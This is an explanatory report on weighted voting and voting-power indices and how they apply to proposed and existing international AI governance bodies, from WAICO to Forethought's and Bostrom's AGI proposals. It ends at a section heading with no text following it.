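# Weighted voting in international AI bodies when only some join and members can split their representation

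## What is weighted voting, and why is a share of votes not a share of power?

In weighted voting, some members of a group cast more votes than others. Shareholders vote this way in companies, with one vote for each share. So do states in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the Council of the European Union, where a state's votes depend on its financial contribution or its population (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, *Weighted Committee Games*, 2019). The founders of an international body that governs artificial intelligence (AI), whether its members are states or companies, also have to decide how many votes each member holds and how many votes are needed to pass a decision.

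A member's share of the votes can be very different from its share of influence. Kurz and colleagues describe a company with three stockholders who own 6, 5 and 2 million shares and settle yes-or-no questions by simple majority. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the holder of 2 million shares has as much say as the holder of 6 million. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give an example in which four voters have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. The three larger voters have equal power and the smallest has none, because 2 votes cannot change the result however the others split.

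The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik warned that the mathematical structure of a voting system may hide a bias in power that nobody intended. Their paper, *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), offered a way to detect it. Researchers still use that method, alongside a rival one that several people invented independently between the 1940s and the 1970s.

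### Members, votes and winning coalitions

A member is a unit that holds a seat in the body and votes there. An actor is the state, union of states or corporate group that controls one or more members. In most bodies each actor controls exactly one member, but a corporate group with two subsidiaries on a council is one actor controlling two members.

A member's weight is the number of votes it holds. The quota is the total weight a proposal needs to pass. A coalition here is any set of members who vote yes on a proposal, whether or not they have agreed to act together. It is a winning coalition if its combined weight is at least the quota.

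Take a council of four AI developers, A, B, C and D, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes and a quota of 51. Mathematicians write this rule as [51; 40, 30, 20, 10]. Four members can divide into yes and no camps in sixteen ways, and in seven of these the proposal passes. Three of the seven winning coalitions contain nobody they could spare:

- A and B, with 70 votes
- A and C, with 60 votes
- B, C and D, with 60 votes

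A and D together have 50 votes, one short of the quota, and so do B and C. If the quota were 50, A and D could pass a measure and B and C could pass its opposite. Designers usually set the quota above half of the total so that two separate groups cannot both win (Aziz and Paterson, 2009, *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*).

A member has a veto if no coalition can win without it. Nobody has a veto in the four-developer council, because B, C and D can win without A, and A can win with either B or C. At a quota of 61, A would have a veto, because the other three hold only 60 votes. At any quota above 90, every member would have one. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014) point out in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* that when every member has a veto, all have equal power whatever their weights.

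Weights can reproduce a veto that was written as a separate legal privilege. For the United Nations Security Council, Kurz and colleagues give each of the five permanent members 7 votes and each of the ten other members 1 vote, with a quota of 39. The five permanent members and any four others have exactly 39 votes. Without any one permanent member, the other fourteen members have only 38, so they cannot pass a resolution.

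The opposite extreme is a powerless member, whose vote never changes the outcome however the others vote. Researchers call such a member a null player or, more loosely, a dummy. A member can be powerless even if it has votes.

D has some power in the four-developer council, because B and C need its votes to beat A. B has 30 votes and C has 20, but the ten extra votes give B no more power than C. In any winning coalition that includes only one of them, the other could take its place and the coalition would still win. The council would make the same decisions if A had 3 votes, B and C had 2 each, D had 1 and the quota were 5.

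### Two indices of voting power

Voting power is how often a member's vote can change the outcome, and a power index measures it. The two indices used most in the literature count different things.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed the simpler count in 1965. As Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, explains it, one lists every possible combination of votes and asks in how many of them a given voter could alter the result by voting differently. A member is critical in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. If $\eta_i$ is the number of coalitions in which member $i$ is critical, the Banzhaf index is that member's share of all such cases:

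$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}$$

In the four-developer council, A is critical in five coalitions: AB, AC, ABC, ABD and ACD. B is critical in AB, ABD and BCD, and C in AC, ACD and BCD. D is critical only in BCD. Nobody is critical in the coalition of all four, because any three members still reach 51. The counts add to twelve, so the indices are 5/12 for A, 3/12 each for B and C, and 1/12 for D.

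This count treats all coalitions as equally likely, as if each member decided its vote by an independent toss of a fair coin. Under the same assumption, the probability that member $i$'s vote decides the outcome is $\eta_i/2^{n-1}$ in a body of $n$ members. L. S. Penrose introduced this measure in 1946, well before Banzhaf, but few noticed. The probability is 5/8 for A, 3/8 for B and for C, and 1/8 for D.

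The difference between a probability and a share matters whenever the voting rule changes. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) warn in *A Priori Voting Power* that the Banzhaf index can compare members only under the same rule, and that comparisons between rules require Penrose's measure. If the four developers switched to unanimity, D's Banzhaf index would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, but its chance of deciding a vote would stay at 1/8. D's index would rise only because the other three developers' chances would fall to 1/8 too.

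Shapley and Shubik's index counts orders of joining instead. Imagine the members entering the yes camp one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota, and the index is the fraction of all orders in which a given member is pivotal. A formula gives the same number without listing the orders:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

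The sum runs over every losing coalition $S$ that member $i$ would turn into a winning one by joining, and $s$ is the number of members in $S$. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Four members can line up in 24 orders. A is pivotal in ten of them, the four in which it comes second after B or C and all six in which it comes third. B is pivotal in six, two each when it comes second after A, third after A and D, and third after C and D. C is also pivotal in six, by the same reasoning. D is pivotal in only two, when it comes third after B and C.

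| Member | Votes | Coalitions in which it is critical | Orders in which it is pivotal | Value of both indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 24 | 5/12 (41.7%) |
| B | 30 | 3 of 12 | 6 of 24 | 3/12 (25%) |
| C | 20 | 3 of 12 | 6 of 24 | 3/12 (25%) |
| D | 10 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 24 | 1/12 (8.3%) |

The two indices agree exactly in this council because a member can tip the result only by joining one or two others, and with four members the Shapley-Shubik formula weights those two cases equally. The indices can differ in larger bodies. Aziz and colleagues consider one member with 2 votes and four members with 1 vote each, under a quota of 5. The larger member's Shapley-Shubik index is 2/5, or 40%, while its Banzhaf index is 5/17, about 29%.

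Even then, the two indices usually rank members in the same order. In *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025) computed both for an enlarged Council of the European Union and reported that the rankings differed in a case they described as rare.

### Influence over a decision, or a share of a prize

When the two indices disagree, the choice between them depends on what a vote is for. Felsenthal and Machover separate two ideas that earlier writers had conflated. One is influence, meaning how far a member can affect whether a proposal passes. The other is the share a member can expect of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence. Shapley and Shubik's index comes from the theory of bargaining games, in which players form coalitions and split the proceeds.

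On this account, the story of members joining in random order is only a way to calculate the index. Many authors, including Aziz and colleagues, present it as the assumption behind the index, which Felsenthal and Machover call a widespread mistake. They think the justification for the index rests on a short list of conditions that Shapley thought any reasonable division of a prize should meet, and they doubt that those conditions settle the matter.

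In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman argued that most collective bodies decide whether to take an action whose consequences fall on everybody, and that the winners cannot divide those consequences among themselves. This describes a council of AI developers voting on a common safety test, where power is better understood as influence over the outcome. If the same council voted on how to divide a research fund, power would be better understood as a share of the prize.

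Researchers who study real institutions tend not to claim that one index is best. Kovács and colleagues report both indices because each has its own justification. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025), which applies another index to the IMF as it stood in March 2025, states that no single index suits every purpose.

### The objection that real members have preferences

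Governments and companies vote according to their interests, alliances and rivalries rather than at random, so an observer often knows before the meeting who will vote with whom. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) based their case against power indices on this fact. They argued that researchers who use the indices either ignore what members want or account for it with methods that give unstable and misleading results. They also objected that the indices leave out the advantage of setting the agenda, which can matter more than a vote.

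Members' preferences can greatly change how much power each has in the four-developer council. Suppose B and C are rivals who oppose each other on every question. If A votes yes, A and whichever of the two agrees with it have at least 60 votes, and the proposal passes. If A votes no, the yes camp has at most 40 votes, and the proposal fails. A therefore decides every question, and D never does, because its vote could matter only if B and C agreed. When preferences are ignored, A's chance of being decisive is 5/8 and D's is 1/8.

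Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-tossing assumption against election results from the United States and Europe. If citizens voted like coin tosses, the chance that one vote decides an election would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters. In the data, it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number itself, because large electorates produce fewer near-ties than coin tosses would. This is strong evidence about citizens in large electorates and less direct evidence about four developers who cast their own votes, although it does show that the assumption can fail badly.

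Felsenthal and Machover concede that nobody should use these figures to measure the actual power of known voters on known issues. They defend the figures as a tool for designing and assessing rules. The people who write a charter fix the weights for years or decades, before anyone knows which questions will come up or who will side with whom. Felsenthal and Machover therefore argue that they should reason from behind what they call a veil of ignorance, considering only the rule itself. Equal voting power in this sense resembles equality before the law, because it gives voters the same formal standing without guaranteeing any results. The theory can also account for procedure by linking several decision-making bodies into one composite rule, so that the calculation includes an agenda-setting body.

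Banzhaf had made the same distinction in 1968, between inequalities built into a voting system and those that arise from how people vote. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little power because of how other people vote, not because of the voting rule. New York's highest court accepted the distinction in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, a case about weighted voting on two county boards. It ruled against both boards' plans, held that such plans should be judged by legislators' theoretical voting power, and required the boards to produce computer analyses.

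The defence is convincing when a charter's drafters do not know how members will line up. It is weaker when they can all see an alignment that will last, such as two developers that have the same controlling shareholder or take orders from the same government. Drafters can then calculate power twice, once from the rule alone and once with the known alignment included. Felsenthal and Machover allow for this, since they treat the figures from the rule alone as a benchmark for measuring the effect of real alliances and preferences.

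### Luxembourg in 1958

The most famous example in the literature of a voting member without power is Luxembourg in the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. In 1958, ministers from the EEC's six founding members met in a Council. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes.

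Luxembourg held almost 6% of the votes, but its vote could never change the outcome. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's single vote would have mattered only if the other yes votes totaled exactly 11. That was impossible because every other member had an even number of votes.

Felsenthal and Machover work through all 64 ways in which the six could divide. France was on the winning side in 42 of them, Belgium in 38 and Luxembourg in 32. Luxembourg did no better than chance, since a member with no influence still agrees with the outcome half of the time. Penrose's measure removes the effect of luck by doubling the success rate and subtracting one, which gives 5/16 for France, 3/16 for Belgium and zero for Luxembourg.

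The rule lasted until 1972. Kovács and colleagues credit Steven Brams and Paul Affuso with what was probably the first academic demonstration of Luxembourg's position, in 1976, after the Community had replaced the weights.

The textbook account of Luxembourg's powerlessness is incomplete, as the economist Alexander Mayer showed in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018). Luxembourg was powerless only when the Council took a weighted vote on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. For weighted votes on other matters, the treaty required 12 votes cast by at least four of the six states. France, Germany and Italy had 12 votes together but were only three states, so a yes from Luxembourg could complete their majority. Every state also had a veto during a transition period that ran to the end of 1965.

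A double majority rule requires both a majority of members and a majority of weight. The *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission*, which merged the institutions of the European Communities, set one for certain decisions on coal and steel, with the same six weights and the same condition that four states agree. The Council of the European Union still uses a double majority, with thresholds that Kovács and colleagues give as 55% of the member states and 65% of the Union's population.

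Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (the Benelux countries) often settled a common position before they met the others. Mayer modelled this by letting the three decide among themselves by majority and then cast their 5 votes together. With the weights and quota unchanged, Luxembourg's Shapley-Shubik index under the rule for Commission proposals rises from zero to 0.10, the same as Belgium's and the Netherlands', because any two of the three can direct all 5 votes.

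### Partial adoption and splitting

Calculations like these assume a fixed list of members, each voting for itself. When international bodies start, often neither assumption holds. Partial adoption of a body means only some of those invited have joined, which can change members' power even if their votes stay the same. Partial adoption of a way of voting means everyone has joined but only some members follow a given practice, as when the Benelux countries voted as a bloc and the other three states did not.

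Splitting means dividing one actor into several members to gain votes or power. Developer A would be splitting if it took two seats through two subsidiaries with 20 votes each. Whether it gained would depend on the rule for allotting votes and on the quota.

An actor with several seats cannot find its power by adding up the power of its members. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of the 1958 Council, where the separate Penrose measures of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125. If the three had committed to always voting together, their bloc of 10 votes would have had a measure of 0.75. The separate measures assume that each state votes independently, which is not true of members under common control.

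## Which international AI bodies exist or are proposed, and how would they vote?

The four-developer council is hypothetical, but governments and researchers have begun to found or design real bodies for governing AI across borders. The most detailed voting rules come from proposals that no state has adopted. The World AI Cooperation Organization has 38 founding members, but its founding announcements do not explain how they will vote. States can also join the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The EU claims 27 votes under the treaty.

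### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

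Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. A ministry release in EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* lists them. By 9 November, a ministry spokesman counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

Any state may join WAICO. Its Council takes decisions, which its Secretariat carries out. The Council can also grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. These details come from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China.

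Neither SESEC nor the Chinese announcements give the Council's voting rule or the number of ratifications needed to bring the agreement into force. Both points need checking against the agreement itself, and SESEC's sources include a Digital Watch page for it.

Estimates of each state's power depend heavily on the missing rule. If each of the 38 states had one vote and a simple majority decided, 20 votes would carry a proposal. China would have the same voting power as Dominica, and under the coin-toss assumption each state would have about a 13% chance of deciding the outcome. If the Council worked by consensus, every state would have a veto, but the chance that any one state's vote decided the outcome would be almost zero, because the other 37 would almost never all vote yes. If votes depended on financial contributions, China might have far more power than any other state.

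The number of voters is also uncertain. China calls all the signatories founding members, but a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification is usually not bound until it ratifies. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, and the ministry spokesman said China was the first to do so. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform's undated *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. WAICO could therefore begin work with far fewer members than signatories.

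Formal votes may also matter less in WAICO than technical capacity. SESEC notes that most members have limited AI capabilities, and leaves open whether the organisation will be genuinely pluralist or will in practice spread Chinese-led standards. A state that relies on another member for models, training and equipment may find it hard to vote against that member, whatever the voting rule.

### Votes in proportion to equity

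*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, contains a much more exact rule. It suggests that a group of mostly democratic countries should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and more cheaply. The proposed project, "Intelsat for AGI", is modelled on the international satellite consortium Intelsat. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

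The plan has nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later by buying equity.

Votes follow equity, which Forethought divides as follows:

- 52% for the United States
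- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for countries in good standing, half of it in equal parts and half by population
- 23% for later members to buy in stages

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has not trained very large AI models without the project's permission and has not attacked member countries. Companies and individuals may buy some of the 23% and receive a share of the profits, but only countries vote. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the development work, so a developer could be both a contractor and an investor but have no say in the project's decisions.

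Most decisions need a simple majority of votes. With 52%, the United States could pass or block any of them alone, so the other members' votes could never change the result, just as Luxembourg's could not in 1958. Forethought accepts this because it thinks the United States would not join without control of ordinary decisions, and it expects that control to make the project faster.

The voting rule for major decisions is supposed to limit US power, but Forethought gives two versions of it. In the main text, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

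The table compares the two versions, assuming that all equity carries votes and that the eight smaller founders hold equal shares of their 15%.

| Members voting yes | Share of votes | Founders in favour | Major decision under the main text | Major decision under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and seven other founders | 65.1% | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |
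| All nine founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States and the buyers of the 23% | 75% | 1 of 9 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, the buyers and five other founders | 84.4% | 6 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |

The United States can veto major decisions in both versions, because the others together hold only 48% of the votes. The other founders are much stronger under the main text, where any four of them could block a major decision even though they would hold only 7.5% of the votes. Under the draft treaty, all eight together could not stop the United States if the countries that bought the remaining equity supported it.

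These figures may understate US power. Equity that companies buy carries no votes, and it is unclear whether the equity set aside for non-members does, so the US share of votes could be well above 52%.

The difference between the versions matters even more because the draft treaty counts amendments as major decisions, so a coalition with two-thirds of the votes could change the voting rule itself. Major decisions also include choosing the company that will develop AGI, setting constraints on the values the AI is trained to follow, releasing models, excluding would-be members and deciding that a country is no longer in good standing.

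Forethought also proposes physical checks on the United States. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These checks would give the smaller founders power that does not depend on their equity. The draft treaty keeps the division of computing capacity but omits the kill switches and the shared encryption.

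The draft also has no clause on when the treaty enters into force. The treaty is meant to be an interim arrangement, replaced within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The European Union would be invited to join, although two of its members, Germany and the Netherlands, would already be founders. Forethought does not explain whether the Union would count as a country for voting, or how its votes would relate to those of Germany and the Netherlands.

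### Two governments with a veto each

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty without weighted votes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Their treaty would stop progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task) until developers can build it safely. They want as many countries as possible to join, but a small Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would make the decisions.

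The Executive Council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves inspections of suspected sites. It also appoints the Director-General of a second organ, the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks AI chips, monitors how people use them and proposes changes to technical rules. The Council can delegate further powers to the technical body.

The Council decides by consensus, so a proposal fails unless both governments agree to it. Either government can also veto the technical body's decisions, but these appear to stand if neither objects.

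If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft is ambiguous about whether the United States or China could cancel the change sooner, because one clause keeps it in effect for thirty days and another gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body.

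With two members and a consensus rule, each government's vote decides the outcome whenever the other votes yes, which happens half the time under the coin-toss assumption. Countries outside the Council have no voting power, although they can ask for an inspection and the Council can invite them to join its discussions. They also can't gain votes by paying more, because Council members fund the whole regular budget and decide how to divide the cost.

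Scher and colleagues leave room for more Council members but do not name them, since they expect governments to bargain over the seats. They want to limit how many members must consent so that the coalition can respond quickly. Each additional veto gives one more government the means to stop a change. If members voted by coin toss and all had to consent, a proposal would pass one time in four with two Council members and one time in 32 with five, and each member's chance of deciding the outcome would fall from 1/2 to 1/16. These figures are not forecasts, because real governments would negotiate before voting.

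The Council must agree by consensus before a suspected site can be inspected, and the draft makes no exception when the site is in a Council member's own territory. This is a weakness because, read literally, the draft would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centres. Either could probably also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement.

The draft offers some protection against this outside the Council. Each of the two governments would run its own verification programme, using its intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share all its information with both. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve, in writing and on site, any training run that used more than $10^{22}$ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Each government could therefore veto any training run above that size in the coalition, including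 those in countries with no seat on the Council.

As a last resort, a state with credible evidence of a dangerous violation could act without a vote. The draft permits cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The Council would review the action for necessity and proportionality. A veto in the Council would therefore not guarantee that a country is safe from the others, and decisions under the agreement would depend partly on the balance of military power.

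### Shareholder votes in an AGI company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests relying on shareholder voting instead of creating a new intergovernmental project. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, investment funds and governments around the world would buy shares in them. Bostrom thinks existing property law may be more robust than a new institution designed for AGI. Foreign investors would also have a stake in the companies' success, which might make rival countries less hostile to them.

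In Bostrom's most detailed example, a single US company issues several classes of shares. A Class A share has 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares. Class B and Class C shares might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with Class C going to key parties as founder shares. Bostrom gives these numbers only to illustrate how a company can separate votes from profits.

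Shareholders' voting power can be very different from their share of ownership. If the company issued one million Class A shares and 1,000 Class C shares, each class would have one million votes, but the Class C shareholders would own only about 0.1% of the shares.

Bostrom also mentions a possible limit of 20% on the shares that any one country's government and citizens could together buy. In the example above, a country could stay far below that limit and still hold half of the votes by buying every Class C share. The company would therefore also need a limit on votes and a reliable way to find out who was behind each shareholding.

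Bostrom argues that open investment would spread profits and influence more evenly than a project owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. For a US government project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because people outside the US would have nothing.

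The comparison is more convincing for profits than for influence, because it assumes that influence is proportional to ownership. That assumption fails if some shares carry 1,000 votes each, or if a single shareholder has 51% of the votes and can decide every question that needs a simple majority.

The government of the country where the company is based could veto shareholders' decisions, even if it owned no shares, by forbidding the company to release a product or develop more advanced models. A composite rule like those Felsenthal and Machover describe would treat the release of a model as a decision that needs approval from both the company and the host government.

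Other governments would have weaker means of influence in addition to their shares. They could regulate the company's products in their own markets and put diplomatic pressure on the host government. Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell, because those shareholders' votes would be worth little if it could take the company over. If the host government broke these promises, other governments could, as a last resort, seize any data centres the company had on their territory.

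### Councils of developers

No body of AI developers with weighted votes appears to exist or to have been proposed in print. Under Forethought's proposal, developers could invest in the project but not vote. In Bostrom's model, the voters are the owners of a company, who may live anywhere, rather than rival companies setting common rules.

Existing arrangements between developers are looser. The September 2026 accord between AI companies and the US government is a set of voluntary commitments. Some people in the industry have called for a mutually agreed framework to pace AI development. Such a framework would need a rule for deciding when and how much to slow down, and weighted voting is one candidate.

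Antitrust law would restrict what a developers' council could decide. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar prohibition. If A, B, C and D voted to delay their next models by six months, this would be an agreement between competitors to hold back their products.

Weighted votes could add to the legal risk. A and B, the two largest developers, have 70 votes between them, enough to impose a delay on C and D. If A and B already had strong models on the market, C and D could argue that the delay protected their rivals from competition.

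The agreement could be unlawful even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence. A council that agreed on how to test models for dangerous abilities would probably face less legal risk than one that set release dates or limited how much computing power its members used.

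Governments could reduce the risk by passing a specific exemption, or by making the rules themselves and asking developers only for advice. Bostrom's plan for a single AGI company would also need similar official help. He suggests the US government could waive antitrust enforcement so that the company could buy its competitors. If A bought B, C and D this way, no council would be left to vote, and control would pass to A's shareholders and the government that regulated it.

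## What should decide how many votes each member gets, and how many are needed?

Founders of an AI body can give each state an equal vote or weight votes by population, contribution, capability, exposure to harm or reliability of judgement. Each principle assumes a different reason why a member deserves a say. In the decades after the Second World War, only about 20% of intergovernmental organisations weighted their votes, while about 45% used majority voting with equal votes and 35% required unanimity, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that its author calls rough.

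### Equality, contribution and exposure

The case for equal votes is that states are sovereign. No state is subject to another, and a decision binds each of them as a whole, so each should have the same say. Most UN agencies work this way. But equal voting counts states rather than people, so governments that represent a small minority of the world's population can outvote the rest. It can also discourage powerful states from joining. Forethought suggests that the United States is not a member of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, because developing countries would not accept weighted voting.

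Founders must also agree on what counts as a state. Scher and colleagues note that the delicate political position of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, complicates their proposed treaty. Companies have no sovereignty, so sovereignty is no reason for a council of developers to treat A and D alike.

Weighting votes by contribution rests on a different premise, that those who pay for a joint project should control it and will not pay otherwise. The IMF, the World Bank and the fusion project ITER follow this principle. In ITER, the European Union has about 45% of the votes and the next largest members about 10% each. The principle suits a joint AI laboratory, which mainly spends its members' money. It suits a regulator less well, because many of the people burdened by its decisions have paid nothing towards its budget.

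Voting weights based on financial contributions can also become outdated. Votes in the World Bank follow ownership shares, which roughly matched members' contributions when the bank began. Critics quoted by Forethought say some large shareholders, especially the United States, have influence out of proportion to what they now pay.

If exposure to harm decides the weights, those who would suffer most from a bad decision get the most votes. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) formalise this idea by looking for the voting rule that maximises the total expected wellbeing of everyone in a union of countries. Under that rule, if people in one country care twice as much about the outcome as people in an otherwise identical country, their representative gets twice the weight. Barberà and Jackson then count everyone equally instead, because intensity of feeling is so hard to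 measure.

An AI body would have the same difficulty, because any government could argue that its workers or its power grid were unusually exposed to AI. For a catastrophe that would affect everyone on Earth, weighting votes by exposure would give the same result as weighting them by population. Founders who want to protect a particular group could instead require that group's separate consent, as the Seabed Authority's Council does by dividing its members into blocs.

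### Population and the square-root law

If people matter equally and a state's representative speaks for its people, larger states should have more power. In 1946, when governments were designing the United Nations, Penrose asked how much more. His answer depends on how often one citizen can decide a national vote.

Take a country of $n$ voters, where $n$ is odd, and suppose that each votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin. One person's vote decides the result only if the other $n-1$ voters split evenly. Writing $n-1$ as $2j$, the chance of an even split is

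$$P=\binom{2j}{j}\frac{1}{2^{2j}}$$

This is 1/2 with three voters and 3/8 with five. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation $m!\approx\sqrt{2\pi m}\,(m/e)^m$ simplifies the expression to

$$P\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi j}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

A voter's chance is therefore about 1 in 1,250 in a country of one million voters and 1 in 2,500 in a country of four million. Quadrupling the number of voters halves each voter's chance.

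A citizen decides the council's vote only if the citizen's vote decides the country's position and the country's vote decides the outcome in the council. If country $i$ has $n_i$ people and $\psi_i$ is the chance that it decides the council's vote, each citizen's chance of doing so is about $\psi_i\sqrt{2/(\pi n_i)}$. This chance is the same for citizens of every country only if $\psi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n_i}$, so a country with four times the people should have twice the voting power.

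Votes proportional to population can miss this target badly. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, imagine a union of one state with 80 million people and eight with 10 million each. If votes follow population and a proposal needs more than half of them, the large state's vote decides the outcome in 255 of the 256 ways the other eight can vote, while a small state's vote decides it in only one of 256. The large state has eight times the population of a small state but 255 times the power, whereas Penrose's law would give it about 2.8 times the power.

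A second argument for square-root weights is that, if every country is large enough and the council decides by simple majority, they minimize the average number of people across the union who disagree with its decisions. A representative who votes yes also overrides everyone in the country who wanted a no, so the country's weight should be proportional to the average gap between the two camps. Under the coin-toss assumption, that gap is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ in a country of $n$ people, or roughly 800 people in a million.

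Among WAICO's members, Indonesia has roughly 600 times as many people as Brunei, so square-root weights would give it about 25 times as many votes. But Penrose's reasoning assumes that governments follow the majority of their citizens. Barberà and Jackson point out that a large country whose dictator ignores public opinion should get less weight than a smaller country whose representative follows it. The square-root law is even less useful for a council of developers, because A, B, C and D have customers and shareholders but no citizens who choose how the company votes.

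### When people in the same country think alike

People in the same country share newspapers, schools and governments, so their opinions aren't independent in the way coin tosses are. If everyone in a country held the same opinion, its representative would speak for all of them, and votes proportional to population would be right.

Barberà and Jackson model the cases in between by dividing each country into blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks form their opinions independently. A country's best weight is the number by which its supporters are expected to exceed its opponents when its representative votes yes. If blocks are the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them, and weights should rise roughly with the square root of population. If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have bigger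 ones, and weights should be proportional to population.

Barberà and Jackson compared weights based on blocks of one million people, and weights based on population, with two sets of rules for the Council of the European Union. The block-based weights explained 96% of the variation in the Treaty of Nice's weights, while population explained 81%. The draft European constitution used population directly. Barberà and Jackson suspected that the right weights lay between the two versions, since Malta probably has fewer blocks than Germany but more than one.

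Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2018) found in *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* that the square-root rule is much more fragile than this compromise suggests. In their model, a council chooses a point on a scale, such as how strict a standard should be, and each representative takes the position of their country's median voter. Each citizen's position is the sum of a personal component and a national component that all compatriots share.

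Without the national component, the median of a large country varies less than the median of a small one, so its representative is usually nearer the centre, where votes are decided. A country with four times the people is twice as likely to be decisive for each vote it holds, so it needs only twice the votes to have four times the influence. A national component spreads the representatives out and removes this advantage. Even if its variance is only one ten-thousandth of the personal variance, in their formula the representative of four million people is 0.6% more likely to be decisive per vote than the representative of one million, and so needs almost four times the votes to have four times the influence.

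Kurz and colleagues do not recommend linear weights for every council. Drafters might have moral reasons to ignore national differences in a constitution meant to last, but they would need to defend that choice. The square-root result also holds only for a simple majority. When national differences are large, giving each country a Shapley-Shubik index proportional to its population works at any quota of half or more, if suitable weights exist.

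Researchers can also try to measure the correlation. *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters in a Curie-Weiss Model* (2025) presents a method for estimating how strongly voters in a group influence one another and derives council weights from the result. In models of this kind, the square-root rule still applies when influence is weak, but a linear rule replaces it once the influence passes a threshold.

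For an AI body, the answer may depend on the subject of the vote. People within each country probably disagree about how cautious AI companies should be, while opinions on chip exports may follow national interests. Kurz and colleagues mention using different weights for different policy areas. Members would then have a reason to fight over how to classify each proposal.

### How the quota brings power into line with votes

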